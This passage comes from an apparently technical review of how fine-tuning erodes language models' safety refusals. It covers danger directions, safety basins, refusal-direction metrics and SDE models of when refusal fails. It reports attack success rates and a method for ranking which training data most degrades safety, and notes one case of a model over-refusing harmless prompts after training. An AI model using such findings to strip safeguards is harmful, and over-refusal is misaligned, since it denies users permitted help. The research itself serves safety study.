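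A link function that is nearly flat up to a projection of about 6 and steep beyond it would produce this pattern. Runs of the same model on Alpaca are consistent with this. The run with 3,000 examples ended at a projection of about 8 and a safety score of 3.8, and the run with 50,000 ended at about 12 and −0.3. Between those endpoints, the score drops by roughly one point per unit of projection, compared with a sixth of a point early in the Dolly run. But these runs can't rule out another explanation, that something the projection doesn't measure changed late in training.

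The projection onto the danger directions rose steadily for all three models on both datasets. The safety score fell slowly and then quickly for Qwen3-8B and Llama-2-7B-Chat on both datasets, and for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on Dolly. On Alpaca, the score for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct declined more evenly.

Wang and colleagues ran a stronger test of the directions by using them to predict which training data would do harm. They computed the weight update that each training example would cause by itself, and scored the example by the update's projection onto the danger direction minus its projection onto the safety direction. They fine-tuned separate models on groups of 1,000 examples. For Qwen3-8B on Dolly, the model trained on the highest-scoring group gave harmful answers to 71.3% of test prompts, compared with 2.6% for the lowest-scoring group. Scores computed with Qwen3-8B also correctly ranked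 the groups by harmfulness for Qwen3-14B, Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

This is good evidence that the directions contain information about safety that carries over between models. It is weaker evidence for a shared boundary, since a correct ranking of datasets doesn't give the projection at which a new model will fail. The scores are probably also somewhat less predictive than these results suggest. They worked best when computed at weights where safety was especially sensitive to movement, and when the most sensitive checkpoint did not predict the damage consistently, Wang and colleagues sometimes used a different one.

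### The safety basin

*Navigating the Safety Landscape* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduced the idea that a model can tolerate some change to its weights before its safety fails abruptly. The researchers added random changes of increasing size to the weights of four chat models and tested each altered model on 80 harmful prompts. They scaled the changes to each layer, so a change of size 0.1 was 10% of the overall size of that layer's weights. They used a simple search for refusal phrases to measure the attack success rate, the share of harmful prompts that the model did not refuse.

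All four models stayed about as safe as before within some distance of their original weights, and beyond it their safety collapsed almost like a step function. Peng and colleagues call the safe region a safety basin. General ability behaved differently, declining gradually as the changes grew. *AsFT* (2025) gives a formal definition: for two random directions $\hat d_1$ and $\hat d_2$, the basin is the set of changes $(\alpha, \beta)$, up to fixed limits, for which

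$$S(\theta + \alpha \hat d_1 + \beta \hat d_2) \le S_{\text{threshold}},$$

where $S$ is usually the attack success rate.

Here, the first-passage time is the step at which fine-tuning takes the model out of the basin. Peng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples for five epochs, and each epoch moved it further from its starting point until it left the basin. When they added 100 safe examples to the harmful ones, the model stayed in the basin and its attack success rate was 0.2%.

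However, the width of the basin in random directions is little help in predicting how far fine-tuning can safely go. In a space of $n$ dimensions, the typical cosine between two random directions is about $\sqrt{2/(\pi n)}$, which for 7 billion weights is about 0.00001. A random direction is therefore almost exactly at right angles to the path of fine-tuning. Peng and colleagues dealt with this by projecting their checkpoints onto the line from the initial weights to the final ones. This projection can be used to draw the path afterwards, but not to forecast the same run, because the line depends on where the run ends.

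They also proposed a score called VISAGE, which averages the safety margin (100 minus the attack success rate) over many random changes to the weights. It was 85.3 for Llama-2 and 73.3 for Vicuna, another chat model. After fine-tuning on ten harmful examples, the attack success rate was 85.2% for Llama-2 and 89.2% for Vicuna. This agrees with the scores, but the comparison covers only two models, and both failed badly.

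*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) measures the fall in VISAGE during training, which makes VISAGE a safety coordinate. VISAGE might reveal a shrinking basin before the refusal rate changes, but measuring it takes a lot of computation. With three directions, 20 points on each and 80 prompts per point, a single check requires 4,800 answers.

If refusal drops sharply at the edge of the basin, the choice of threshold hardly matters, because a model would cross 90% and 50% refusal at almost the same time. Fine-tuning on ordinary data often doesn't show such a sharp drop. Cao and colleagues' median curve levelled off after a rise of about 20 points, which is hard to interpret as crossing a sharp edge unless the weights had nearly stopped moving.

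The location of the edge also depends on the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a user's message, and not only on the weights. Removing the system prompt lowered the VISAGE score of one version of Mistral from 74 to 21. Despite its name, a safety basin is not necessarily a valley in the fine-tuning loss. If the loss slopes steadily down toward the edge, nothing keeps the model inside the basin.

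### Measuring refusal inside the model

Instead of the weights, a researcher can track what they produce. As a language model processes a prompt, each layer outputs a long list of numbers called a hidden state. Asif and Amiri (2026), in *RefusalGuard*, started from earlier findings that a few directions in this space control refusal. They identified $m$ such directions in the original model and collected them as the columns of a matrix $B_0$. For the hidden state $h$ of a harmful prompt, two of their measures are

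$$\text{magnitude} = \lVert B_0^\top h\rVert, \qquad \text{alignment} = \frac{\lVert B_0^\top h\rVert}{\lVert h\rVert}.$$

Magnitude measures how strongly the prompt activates the refusal directions, and alignment measures this relative to the size of the whole hidden state. To measure instability, they found the refusal directions again at a later checkpoint, collected them in $B_t$, and computed

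$$\text{rotation} = 1 - \frac{1}{m}\lVert B_0^\top B_t\rVert_* ,$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_*$ is the sum of a matrix's singular values. Rotation is 0 if the old and new directions span the same space and 1 if the two spaces are at right angles.

In one run of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, all three measures changed steadily as safety declined. The last column below comes from a logistic curve in alignment alone, with a steepness of 7.8 and a midpoint of 0.58:

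| Step | Alignment | Magnitude (relative to start) | Rotation | Attack success | Logistic curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 7% | 7.1% |
| 100 | 0.85 | 0.93 | 0.07 | 11% | 10.9% |
| 200 | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.13 | 17% | 16.3% |
| 400 | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.19 | 23% | 23.7% |
| 700 | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.25 | 31% | 31.4% |
| 1,000 | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.31 | 41% | 40.4% |

Six points on a smooth curve are easy to fit, so a second run provides a better test. Asif and Amiri repeated the training with a penalty on changes to the hidden state along the refusal directions, a method they call RefusalGuard. After 1,000 steps, alignment was still 0.84 and attack success was 12%. The logistic curve from the first run matches attack success at every checkpoint of the second to within half a percentage point. Alignment reached 0.85 after 100 steps without the penalty and after 700 steps with it,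 and attack success was 11% both times. In this case, attack success depended on alignment, regardless of how many steps it took to reach that level.

This is the most encouraging result for a single safety coordinate, but it comes from one model and two closely related runs. It also doesn't establish that alignment is the right coordinate, because magnitude and rotation pass the same check about as well. Alignment at the end of ordinary training also differed by layer, at 0.63 for layer 16 and 0.71 for layer 8, so each layer would need its own boundary.

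*Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* reports a much less encouraging result from fine-tuning Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on three tasks in turn: writing code, summarizing German news and answering science questions. Some runs used only the task data, while others also used 500 stored safety examples. Supervised replay trained the model to reproduce the stored answers, which included refusals, and distillation trained it to match the original model's token scores on the same examples. Some runs combined the two methods.

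The researchers defined the refusal direction as the average hidden state for harmful prompts minus the average for harmless ones. They then measured the cosine between each final model's refusal direction and the original model's, where 1 means that the direction hasn't changed. These are averages over three task orders:

| Training | Mistral: cosine | Mistral: attack success | Llama: cosine | Llama: attack success |
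|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 1.000 | 52.1% | 1.000 | 5.8% |
| Task data only | 0.737 | 69.6% | 0.891 | 38.3% |
| With supervised replay | 0.718 | 1.0% | 0.827 | 1.2% |
| With distillation | 0.976 | 46.7% | 0.995 | 4.9% |
| With both | 0.960 | 7.1% | 0.992 | 1.4% |

On Mistral, task data alone and supervised replay turned the refusal direction by almost the same amount, but the attack success rate was 69.6% after task data alone and 1.0% after supervised replay. No link function can map nearly the same cosine to both rates. Adding the length of the refusal direction as a second coordinate would not help much on Llama, where the length was 2.43 after task data alone and 2.51 after supervised replay.

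Supervised replay seems to have built a new kind of refusal instead of preserving the old one. Removing the extracted refusal direction from Llama's hidden states eliminated 71% of refusals in the model trained with distillation, but only 6% in the model trained with supervised replay. After supervised replay, Mistral also became more cautious in general, refusing 66.4% of a set of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, up from 13.0%.

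The cosine could still be useful for fine-tuning without safety examples, where it fell as attack success rose in both models. But many developers mix safety examples into their training data, and the cosine fails as a coordinate when they do, so its range of use is narrow. It also measures something different from Asif and Amiri's alignment. The refusal direction can stay the same while harmful prompts activate it less, which would change the alignment but not the cosine.

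### What one coordinate can miss

A danger direction built from known harmful training may miss other ways refusal can fail. If refusal weakens through weight changes at right angles to that direction, the projection stays flat and gives no warning. Wang and colleagues got similar results from two harmful datasets, which is somewhat reassuring, but both directions came from training on openly unsafe answers.

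The opposite error is also possible, because the projection could rise for reasons unrelated to safety. The danger directions and the benign runs both came from supervised fine-tuning, while the safety direction came from preference training. Some of the steady rise could therefore be movement that any supervised fine-tuning would cause. Wang and colleagues did not include a direction built from harmless supervised training, which would have been a useful control.

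In *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) conclude that the main directions in which safety or alignment training changes a model's weights affect its behaviour strongly in general and have no special connection to safety. They found these directions in five Llama and Qwen models, then fine-tuned the models on mathematics or on harmful answers. Keeping only the part of each weight change along these directions preserved more of the mathematical skill or harmfulness than keeping an equally large random part. When they trained on a mixture of the two and removed the part along these directions, mathematical skill and harmfulness fell together.

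This objection applies only indirectly to Wang and colleagues, whose danger directions came from harmful training. A coordinate also doesn't have to be specific to safety to predict failure on one dataset. The problem would appear on other datasets, because a measure of general learning would keep rising even if refusal were intact. School mathematics would be a good test case, since the evidence on it conflicts. Cao and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct kept its refusals after training on GSM8K, while Asif and Amiri report attack success rates of 34–39% for the same model and dataset with a different training recipe. A good coordinate should have different values for these two outcomes.

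A coordinate that correlates with refusal is enough for forecasting as long as the next run resembles the previous ones. If the developer changes the data or the training method, it matters more whether the coordinate is connected to the cause of failure. Wang and colleagues tested this by moving the weights directly along the danger directions, without any fine-tuning on ordinary data, and safety fell steadily in all three models. Such movement is therefore sufficient to reduce safety, but it may not have caused the decline in the benign runs, where the weights also moved in many other directions. Some fall was also to be expected, because the danger direction leads to a model trained on harmful answers.

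Asif and Amiri's penalty is better evidence about fine-tuning itself, because it changed the coordinate during training. A moderate penalty reduced final attack success from 41% to 12%. Performance on the intended tasks fell only from 0.781 to 0.772, so the penalty did not work simply by stopping the model from learning.

The hardest requirement to meet may be that the coordinate's future doesn't depend on hidden history. The sequential runs on Llama happen to test this directly, with attack success rate as the coordinate. One run trained on code and then summaries, and another on summaries and then code. Both reached an attack success rate of 30.4%. After both then trained on the same science questions, their rates were 43.3% and 52.1%, respectively. Repeats of the first order with three seeds had a standard deviation of 2.5 points, so the gap of almost nine points is probably not just chance,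 although it comes from one run of each order. Science questions raised the original model's attack success rate much less, from 5.8% to 10.4%.

A second coordinate, such as another internal measure or the first coordinate's recent speed, might capture some of this missing information. The boundary would then be a curve instead of a single value, and estimating it would take many more runs. If ten values of one coordinate are enough to trace a link function, two coordinates could require up to a hundred combinations.

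Researchers could test whether the extra coordinate is worth adding by finding pairs of checkpoints with the same coordinate value but different training histories. They would continue training each checkpoint on the same data with several seeds and compare the distributions of failure steps. If the distributions differed by more than chance would explain, the coordinate would omit something that affects when refusal fails.

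## Approximating SGD by drift and noise

Fine-tuning moves a safety coordinate in separate jumps whose distribution is unknown and changes with the weights, which makes crossing times very hard to calculate. A diffusion approximation replaces the jumps with a continuous random process that has the same average movement and variance. Crossing-time formulas exist for many such processes, but the accuracy of the result depends on how closely the continuous process matches the original one.

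### From training steps to a continuous process

*Stochastic Modified Equations and Dynamics of Stochastic Gradient Algorithms I* (Li, Tai and E, 2018) derives the approximation for SGD by matching the mean and covariance of a single step. Step $n$ changes the weights by $-\eta\nabla L(\theta_n) - \eta\,\xi_n$, where the gradient noise $\xi_n$ has mean zero and a covariance matrix $\Sigma(\theta_n)$ that describes how strongly the noise varies in each direction. The change therefore has mean $-\eta\nabla L(\theta_n)$ and covariance $\eta^2\Sigma(\theta_n)$.

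Now let $t = \eta n$ be the training time, so that each step takes a time $\eta$. The stochastic differential equation (SDE) that matches the update is

$$d\Theta_t = -\nabla L(\Theta_t)\,dt + \sqrt{\eta}\;\Sigma(\Theta_t)^{1/2}\,dW_t .$$

Here $\Theta_t$ is the continuous approximation of the weights, and $\Sigma^{1/2}$ is the matrix whose square is $\Sigma$. $W_t$ is Brownian motion, a random path whose changes over separate intervals are independent. Over an interval of length $s$, the change in each component of $W$ is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance $s$.

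One SGD step corresponds to a time $\eta$ in the equation. Over that time, the first term moves the weights by about $-\eta\nabla L$. The second term has covariance $\eta\,\Sigma$ per unit of time, so it adds noise with covariance $\eta^2\Sigma$. Both match the SGD step. Without the factor $\sqrt\eta$, the noise variance would be too large by a factor of $1/\eta$, or 1,000 at a learning rate of 0.001.

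The approximation matches only the mean and covariance of the noise in SGD. That is usually enough if many small steps add up before the crossing, because sums of many independent errors are close to normally distributed. The approximation can fail if the noise is heavy-tailed, so that a few huge gradients dominate the sum.

### Drift and noise along a safety coordinate

If the safety coordinate is a projection onto a fixed direction $v$ of length one, like Wang and colleagues' danger projection, its equation follows directly from the one for the weights:

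$$dx_t = -\langle \nabla L(\Theta_t), v\rangle\,dt + \sqrt{\eta\, v^\top \Sigma(\Theta_t)\, v}\;dW_t ,$$

where $W_t$ is now a single Brownian motion. Asif and Amiri's alignment is a nonlinear function of the weights, and for a coordinate $x = \phi(\theta)$ of that kind an extra term appears. Expanding $\phi$ to second order around the current weights gives

$$\phi(\theta + \delta) \approx \phi(\theta) + \nabla\phi^\top\delta + \tfrac12\,\delta^\top \nabla^2\phi\;\delta .$$

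The random part of $\delta$ averages to zero, but its square does not, so noise changes the coordinate even on average. In continuous time this is Itô's formula:

$$dx_t = \Big[-\nabla\phi^\top\nabla L + \frac{\eta}{2}\operatorname{tr}\!\big(\Sigma\,\nabla^2\phi\big)\Big]dt + \sqrt{\eta}\;\nabla\phi^\top\Sigma^{1/2}\,dW_t .$$

The trace, written tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. For a linear coordinate, $\nabla^2\phi$ is zero and the extra term vanishes.

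The term matters a great deal when the coordinate is distance from the starting weights. Suppose the average gradient is zero, and noise moves the weights by 0.005 per step (one standard deviation) in each of 1,000 directions. After 400 steps, the position along any one direction has a standard deviation of only 0.1, but the typical distance from the start is about 3.2, because the squared movements add up over all the directions. A tester who tracked distance would see steady movement away from the original model even though no direction had any drift.

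In general, the extra term is proportional to the learning rate, so it is small compared with the main drift unless the noise is large or the coordinate is strongly curved.

Both equations still contain the full weights on the right-hand side. A model in one coordinate replaces the drift and noise with their typical values at each $x$:

$$dx_t = \mu(x_t)\,dt + \sqrt{\frac{\eta}{B}}\;\sigma(x_t)\,dW_t .$$

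Here $\mu(x)$ is the drift per unit of training time and $\sigma(x)$ is the standard deviation of the noise from a single example. This step assumes the Markov property, which no theorem about SGD justifies for a coordinate chosen because it correlates with refusal.

### How the learning rate and batch size enter

In one step with learning rate $\eta$ and batch size $B$, the coordinate moves by $\eta\mu$ on average, with variance $\eta^2\sigma^2/B$.

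In an invented model with $\mu = 2$, $\sigma = 20$ and a boundary 2 units from the start, the average failure step is the distance to the boundary divided by the drift per step. The standard deviation of the failure step is roughly the scatter in position at the average failure step, divided by the drift per step.

| Learning rate | Batch size | Average failure step | Standard deviation | Coefficient of variation | Samples seen |
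|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 16 | 1,000 | 79 | 0.08 | 16,000 |
| 0.002 | 16 | 500 | 56 | 0.11 | 8,000 |
| 0.001 | 32 | 1,000 | 56 | 0.06 | 32,000 |
| 0.002 | 32 | 500 | 40 | 0.08 | 16,000 |

Doubling the learning rate alone makes the failure step less predictable relative to its mean. Doubling both the learning rate and the batch size keeps the coefficient of variation and the number of samples seen the same as in the first row, because the continuous equation depends on the two settings only through their ratio $\eta/B$.

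To train faster on more processors, developers use the linear scaling rule, which multiplies the learning rate by the same factor as the batch size. Smith, Elsen and De (2020), in *On the Generalization Benefit of Noise in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, derive the rule by adding up several consecutive small steps and comparing the total with one larger step that has the same ratio of learning rate to batch size, $\eta/B$. The noise in each small step need not be Gaussian, as long as the total noise is approximately Gaussian. However, the gradient must hardly change over the combined steps, so the rule holds only while the learning rate is well below a critical value.

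Many recipes also change the learning rate during a run. If step $i$ uses $\eta_i$, the training time after $n$ steps is $t_n = \eta_0 + \dots + \eta_{n-1}$. In this time the drift term is the same as before, and the noise term uses the current learning rate:

$$d\Theta_t = -\nabla L(\Theta_t)\,dt + \sqrt{\eta(t)}\;\Sigma(\Theta_t)^{1/2}\,dW_t .$$

Suppose the learning rate falls linearly to zero over 200 steps. The run covers only as much training time as 100 steps at the peak rate, and three quarters of that time has passed by step 100. With a steady drift, a typical run would not reach a boundary that takes 120 steps to reach at the peak rate. A degradation curve plotted against steps would also flatten late in the run, even though the model had not become more resistant.

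*Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) checks an SDE with a changing learning rate in a simple model where each weight evolves separately. The SDE's expected final loss was almost identical to the exact value for the discrete steps and to the average of simulated runs. This supports using the SDE for averages at the end of a run, but not for crossing times.

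### Adam and the square-root rule

The scalings above may not apply to the many fine-tuning studies that used AdamW, a version of Adam that also shrinks the weights slightly at each step. For each weight, Adam keeps a running average of the gradient and another of the squared gradient. It moves the weight by $\eta$ times the first average divided by the square root of the second.

If the noise is much larger than the average gradient, that square root is approximately the standard deviation of the noise, which is proportional to $1/\sqrt B$. The average movement per step is then proportional to $\eta\sqrt B$, while the variance each step adds is proportional to $\eta^2$ and does not depend on $B$. After $n$ steps, the accumulated drift is proportional to $n\eta\sqrt B$ and the accumulated variance to $n\eta^2$. If the batch size is multiplied by $\kappa$ and the number of steps is divided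 by $\kappa$, multiplying the learning rate by $\sqrt\kappa$ keeps both quantities the same.

Malladi, Lyu and colleagues (2022) proved in *On the SDEs and Scaling Rules for Adaptive Gradient Algorithms* that an SDE approximates Adam under certain conditions, with $n$ steps corresponding to a time of $n\eta^2$ instead of $n\eta$. Their scaling rule also multiplies $1-\beta_1$ and $1-\beta_2$ by $\kappa$, where $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ determine how quickly Adam's running averages discount past gradients. It divides $\epsilon$, a small constant that prevents division by zero, by $\sqrt\kappa$.

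The proof requires a smooth loss, noise that dominates the average gradient, and limits on the noise's skewness and higher moments. It applies only after an initial phase, because Adam's first steps are erratic. In large-scale experiments, models trained with small and large batches under this rule differed by at most 1.5 percentage points in accuracy on images and 0.5 in perplexity (a measure of prediction error) on text.

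Doubling the batch size leaves the average failure step unchanged under SGD. Under Adam, when noise dominates and the drift is steady, failure comes after 29% fewer steps but 41% more samples. Qi, Zeng and colleagues compared batch sizes over one epoch and found that smaller batches generally did more harm. Both scalings agree with this finding, since going from 64 to 16 would have multiplied the total drift by four under the SGD scaling and by two under Adam's.

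Monzio Compagnoni, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Methods through the Lens of SDEs*, argue that the earlier equation for Adam is accurate mainly near a minimum of the loss. They derived new equations that don't require the noise to dominate. Their simplest case, SignSGD, moves every weight by exactly $\eta$ in the direction opposite to the sign of its gradient. If the noise is Gaussian and the average gradient is $r$ times its standard deviation, the average movement per step is

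$$\eta\,\operatorname{erf}\!\left(\frac{r}{\sqrt2}\right),$$

where erf is the error function, which rises from 0 towards 1. At $r = 0.1$ this is $0.08\eta$, and quadrupling the batch size doubles $r$ and raises the movement to $0.16\eta$. At $r = 3$ the movement is already $0.997\eta$, so a larger batch makes almost no difference. The effect of batch size on the average failure step therefore depends on the ratio of gradient to noise during the fine-tuning run, which somebody would have to measure.

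Monzio Compagnoni and colleagues also propose a square-root rule, but theirs changes the running averages less. If the batch size rises fourfold and $\beta_2$ starts at 0.999, Malladi and colleagues' rule sets $\beta_2$ to 0.996 and the newer rule sets it to 0.998. The newer rule is designed to preserve the final loss and the relative speeds of the running averages, not the whole path of training, so there is no particular reason to expect it to preserve the distribution of failure times.

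### Why accurate averages can give inaccurate crossing times

Li, Tai and E proved that their SDE is a weak approximation of SGD. A weak approximation of order $\alpha$ satisfies

$$\max_{n \le T/\eta}\big|\,E\,g(\theta_n) - E\,g(\Theta_{\eta n})\,\big| \le C\,\eta^{\alpha}$$

for every sufficiently smooth function $g$ that does not grow too fast. $T$ is a fixed amount of training time, and the constant $C$ can depend on $g$ and $T$ but not on $\eta$. The standard SDE for SGD has order 1, so halving the learning rate halves the bound on the error. This is still the usual standard of accuracy: Monzio Compagnoni, Stanghellini and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Methods Are Preferable in High Privacy Settings*, use the same equation for SGD and the same kind of guarantee.

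An order-1 guarantee can't establish that the predicted variation between seeds is right. *Towards Continuous-Time Approximations for Stochastic Gradient Descent without Replacement* (2025) notes that gradient flow is also a first-order approximation of SGD. Gradient flow is the same equation without the noise term, so it predicts that every run fails at exactly the same step. It qualifies because the noise variance at a fixed time is proportional to $\eta$, so leaving out the noise changes averages by no more than the permitted error.

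The guarantee is also limited because it compares the two processes at a single time, while a crossing time depends on the whole path. If 5% of runs are in the failure region at each of 50 checks, the share that has failed at least once could be 5% (if they are the same runs every time) or 92% (if each check is independent).

Even an approximation that closely matches whole paths may get the exit times wrong. A path that just touches the boundary and turns back counts as having crossed, but an almost identical path that stops slightly short may not cross until much later, if ever. *Approximating exit times of continuous Markov processes* (2019) discusses a diffusion for which convergence of the paths would not imply convergence of the exit times, because the exit time is discontinuous in this way.

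Finally, a continuous path, unlike a discrete one, can cross the boundary and return between two steps. *First time to exit of a continuous Itô process* (Bouchard, Geiss and Gobet, 2013) shows under general conditions that checking a diffusion only at intervals of length $h$ gives an average error of order $\sqrt h$ in the exit time. Making the interval 100 times shorter reduces the error only about tenfold. *Multilevel estimation of expected exit times and other functionals of stopped diffusions* (2017) describes a correction by Gobet and Menozzi that makes the error proportional to $h$ by treating a path as having exited if it comes close enough to the boundary.

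These results assume noise of a fixed size, but the noise in the SGD equation shrinks with the learning rate. The discrepancy is then a roughly constant number of steps, which depends on the ratio of noise to drift. In the first row of the invented example, the noise in one step is 2.5 times the drift, and the discrete process crosses about 1.5 steps later than the continuous one. If the noise were 100 times the drift, the delay would be nearly 60 steps, which is longer than some runs that break refusal.

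Keslin and Wu (2026), in *Strong Gaussian Approximation of Constant Learning Rate SGD*, prove the kind of result that crossing times need. They construct a Gaussian process alongside the SGD path and bound the largest gap between the two over a whole stretch of training. If the gap along the coordinate exceeds $r$ with probability at most $\delta$, then for a boundary $b$ above the starting point,

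$$P(G \text{ crosses } b + r) - \delta \;\le\; P(\text{SGD crosses } b) \;\le\; P(G \text{ crosses } b - r) + \delta ,$$

where $G$ is the Gaussian process. Moving the boundary slightly in each direction brackets the crossing probability.

Their simulations agree closely with the theory. In an invented portfolio that SGD adjusts, the simulated probability of bankruptcy within 4,096 steps was 23.972%, compared with 23.978% from the Gaussian process. For a small logistic regression, the two cumulative distributions of the largest error reached during a run differed by at most 1.3 percentage points at each of the three learning rates they tried.

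But the theorem assumes a strongly convex loss, which curves upward in every direction and has a single minimum. Neural network losses are not strongly convex. The result for individual steps also measures time only from when SGD has settled near that minimum. In the logistic experiment with a learning rate of 1/128, this meant discarding about 39,700 steps before observing 4,096. Refusal often fails within the first 50 steps of fine-tuning, while the model is still moving away from its starting point. Keslin and Wu list nonconvex problems as future work.

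### Large learning rates, short runs and momentum

The original theorem applies to very small learning rates and doesn't specify how small. *On the Validity of Modeling SGD with Stochastic Differential Equations (SDEs)* (Li, Malladi and Arora, 2021) introduces SVAG, a practical algorithm for testing whether the approximation still holds at the learning rates people use. SVAG replaces each training step with $l$ smaller ones, each with learning rate $\eta/l$ and $l$ times the noise variance. For $l = 2$, each small step uses 1.37 times the gradient from one batch minus 0.37 times the gradient from another. SVAG has the same drift and variance per unit of training time as SGD, and it converges to the SDE as $l$ grows.

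They trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. With a batch size of 128 and a learning rate of 0.8, accuracy followed nearly the same curve for every $l$ from 1 to 32, so SGD was close to its SDE. When the batch size and learning rate were both eight times larger, SVAG converged to a different curve from SGD. The linear scaling rule also failed at that batch size.

The shape of the noise seemed to matter less than the size of the steps. In a related experiment, SGD reached a test accuracy of 89.4%, and gradient descent with artificial Gaussian noise of the same covariance reached 89.3%. These comparisons measured only accuracy, so they don't establish that crossing times would also agree. One could test this for refusal by fine-tuning with ordinary steps and with SVAG, then comparing the training times at which refusal fails.

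Short runs are a more serious problem when this approximation is applied to refusal. When a model fails at the third or fourth step, as Qi, Panda and colleagues' model did, a normal approximation to the sum of the steps is hard to justify, and simulating the steps directly would be easier. Adam's first step also differs from later ones. Its running averages then contain only one gradient, so after the usual correction for their short history, Adam moves almost every weight by the full learning rate, however small its gradient.

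The noise also changes during training. Once the model fits its training examples well, their individual gradients shrink, and so does the noise. In the one-coordinate equation, $\sigma(x)$ would then fall as $x$ rises. An approximation that assumes constant noise, estimated from the first few steps, would overstate the scatter near the boundary. It could understate the scatter if the model passed through a region where the gradients of different examples point in very different directions.

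Momentum makes each SGD update depend on past gradients as well as the current one. The update uses a velocity $u_n = \beta u_{n-1} - \hat g_n$, where $\hat g_n$ is the current batch gradient, and moves the weights by $\eta u_n$. With $\beta = 0.9$ and a constant gradient, the velocity approaches ten times the gradient in magnitude, so the long-run drift is the same as with plain SGD at ten times the learning rate. But because the velocity starts at zero, the weights end up nine steps behind that plain run. This lag matters for a failure at step 25 but hardly at all for one at step 1,000.

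Two runs at the same $x$ can also have different velocities, so one may be about to cross while the other is turning back. A first-passage model must therefore include velocity in its state, unless the crossing takes long enough for the effect of past gradients to average out. Li, Tai and E derive a separate SDE for SGD with momentum.

### How the order of the examples changes crossing times

The standard SDE assumes that each batch is an independent draw from the dataset. Most training software instead shuffles the dataset and goes through it once per epoch, a method called random reshuffling. If early batches contain too many examples of one kind, fewer remain for later batches, so the errors partly cancel. If the weights barely moved during an epoch, the accumulated noise would have half the variance that independent draws give halfway through, and zero variance at the end. *Towards Continuous-Time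 Approximations for Stochastic Gradient Descent without Replacement* therefore replaces ordinary Brownian motion with an "epoched" version that has this dependence within each epoch.

This could affect forecasts of the spread between seeds. Cao and colleagues' runs made a single pass over 1,600 examples, taking 200 steps with a batch size of 8. If every seed used the same 1,600 examples, the independent-noise formula would probably overestimate how much their order contributed to the differences between seeds at step 200.

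In *Sampling and Curvature in First-Exit Comparisons for Momentum SGD*, Haiyi Li (2026) proves that exit times can differ even when the whole distribution of gradients matches, not just the variance. Li constructs two small pools of training examples, with strongly convex losses, that have exactly the same distribution of gradients at every setting of the weights. The pools therefore have the same distribution of exit times if examples are drawn independently. With reshuffling, however, the probability of leaving a certain region within two steps is 1/2 for one pool and 0 for the other.

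A simplified version with two examples shows how this can happen. The weight starts at 0, each step moves it by 1, and the boundary is at a distance of 2 on either side:

| Position | Pool A: example 1 | Pool A: example 2 | Pool B: example 1 | Pool B: example 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | right | left | right | left |
| +1 | left | right | right | left |
| −1 | right | left | right | left |

At each position, both pools contain one push to the right and one to the left. Reshuffling uses each example once. Starting with example 1 takes the weight to +1 in both pools. Example 2 then pushes it out of the region to +2 in pool A and back to 0 in pool B. Starting with example 2 brings the weight back to 0 in both pools, so the exit probability is 1/2 for A and 0 for B.

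A forecaster who knows only the gradient distributions must give both pools the same probability, and will be wrong by at least 0.25 for one of them. Li also constructs pairs of pools whose gradient distributions are arbitrarily close but whose two-step exit probabilities still differ by 1/2. These pools are deliberate worst cases, and ordinary datasets may behave much better. But they rule out any general theorem that derives reshuffled crossing times from the mean and covariance of the gradient alone.

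Li next considers persistent sampling, which keeps the current batch with some probability and otherwise draws a new one. In the simplest case, the weight moves at a constant speed $c$ and reverses direction at random at a rate $\lambda$. The average time to leave the interval from $-R$ to $R$, starting in the middle, is

$$\frac{R^2}{2D} + \frac{R}{c}, \qquad D = \frac{c^2}{2\lambda}.$$

The first term is the diffusion approximation. The second is the time needed to travel straight to the boundary, which the diffusion leaves out because Brownian motion has no maximum speed. With $R = 10$, $c = 1$ and $\lambda = 1$, the diffusion gives 100 and the correct answer is 110. If reversals are ten times rarer, the diffusion gives 10 and the correct answer is 20. Li proves a more general version of this comparison in one dimension, if the steps are small and no batch's gradient is zero anywhere in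 the region. The theorem doesn't cover fine-tuning with fresh batches, but the example shows how inaccurate a diffusion can be when the process travels much of the way to the boundary without reversing.

Using the actual sequence of batches can give better predictions. Li trained 32 logistic regressions on 17 features from images of digits or clothing, then calculated upper and lower limits for the exit step from the batches and their curvature, meaning how fast each batch's gradient changes with the weights. The target, set in advance, was an interval at most 20 steps wide and at least 5 steps narrower than one from the average curvature, and 29 of the 32 runs met it. The average width fell from 30.9 steps to 5.1, although in a later check, a better way of bounding the error around the average-curvature path gave about 90% of the improvement. The method provides guaranteed limits but is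 slower than simulating the training, taking 0.18 seconds per path compared with 0.005, and the computation required grows with the cube of the number of weights.

The experiments most relevant to fine-tuning used four small image networks: a multilayer perceptron, a convolutional network, ResNet-18 and a vision transformer. Li continued each from a common starting state for up to 1,000 steps, using momentum of 0.9, and recorded when the weights first left a ball around that state. This table gives the restricted mean exit time relative to independent batches, so values below 1 mean earlier exits:

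| Network | Each batch used 4 times on average | Each batch used 20 times on average |
|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | 0.61 | 1.61 |
| Convolutional network | 0.43 | 0.86 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.91 | 1.21 |
| Vision transformer | 0.41 | 0.72 |

All these samplers have the same gradient distribution at any given weights, so a diffusion fitted to single steps would predict a ratio of 1 throughout. Li had expected more reuse to cause earlier exits, but this was wrong in all four networks. A second experiment with new seeds confirmed that exits came earliest when each batch was used two to four times on average. With 50 uses, exits took 1.4 to 3.4 times as long as with independent batches. The early exits seem to depend on momentum, because without it, more reuse only delayed exits in the vision transformer. They also don't follow from Li's small-step theory, whose predicted scaling with the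 learning rate failed in two networks and couldn't be tested in a third.

Reshuffling had a smaller effect, with ratios between 0.81 and 1.07. This result is more reassuring for ordinary fine-tuning than the two-pool theorem is, although each network had only three or four independently trained starting points.

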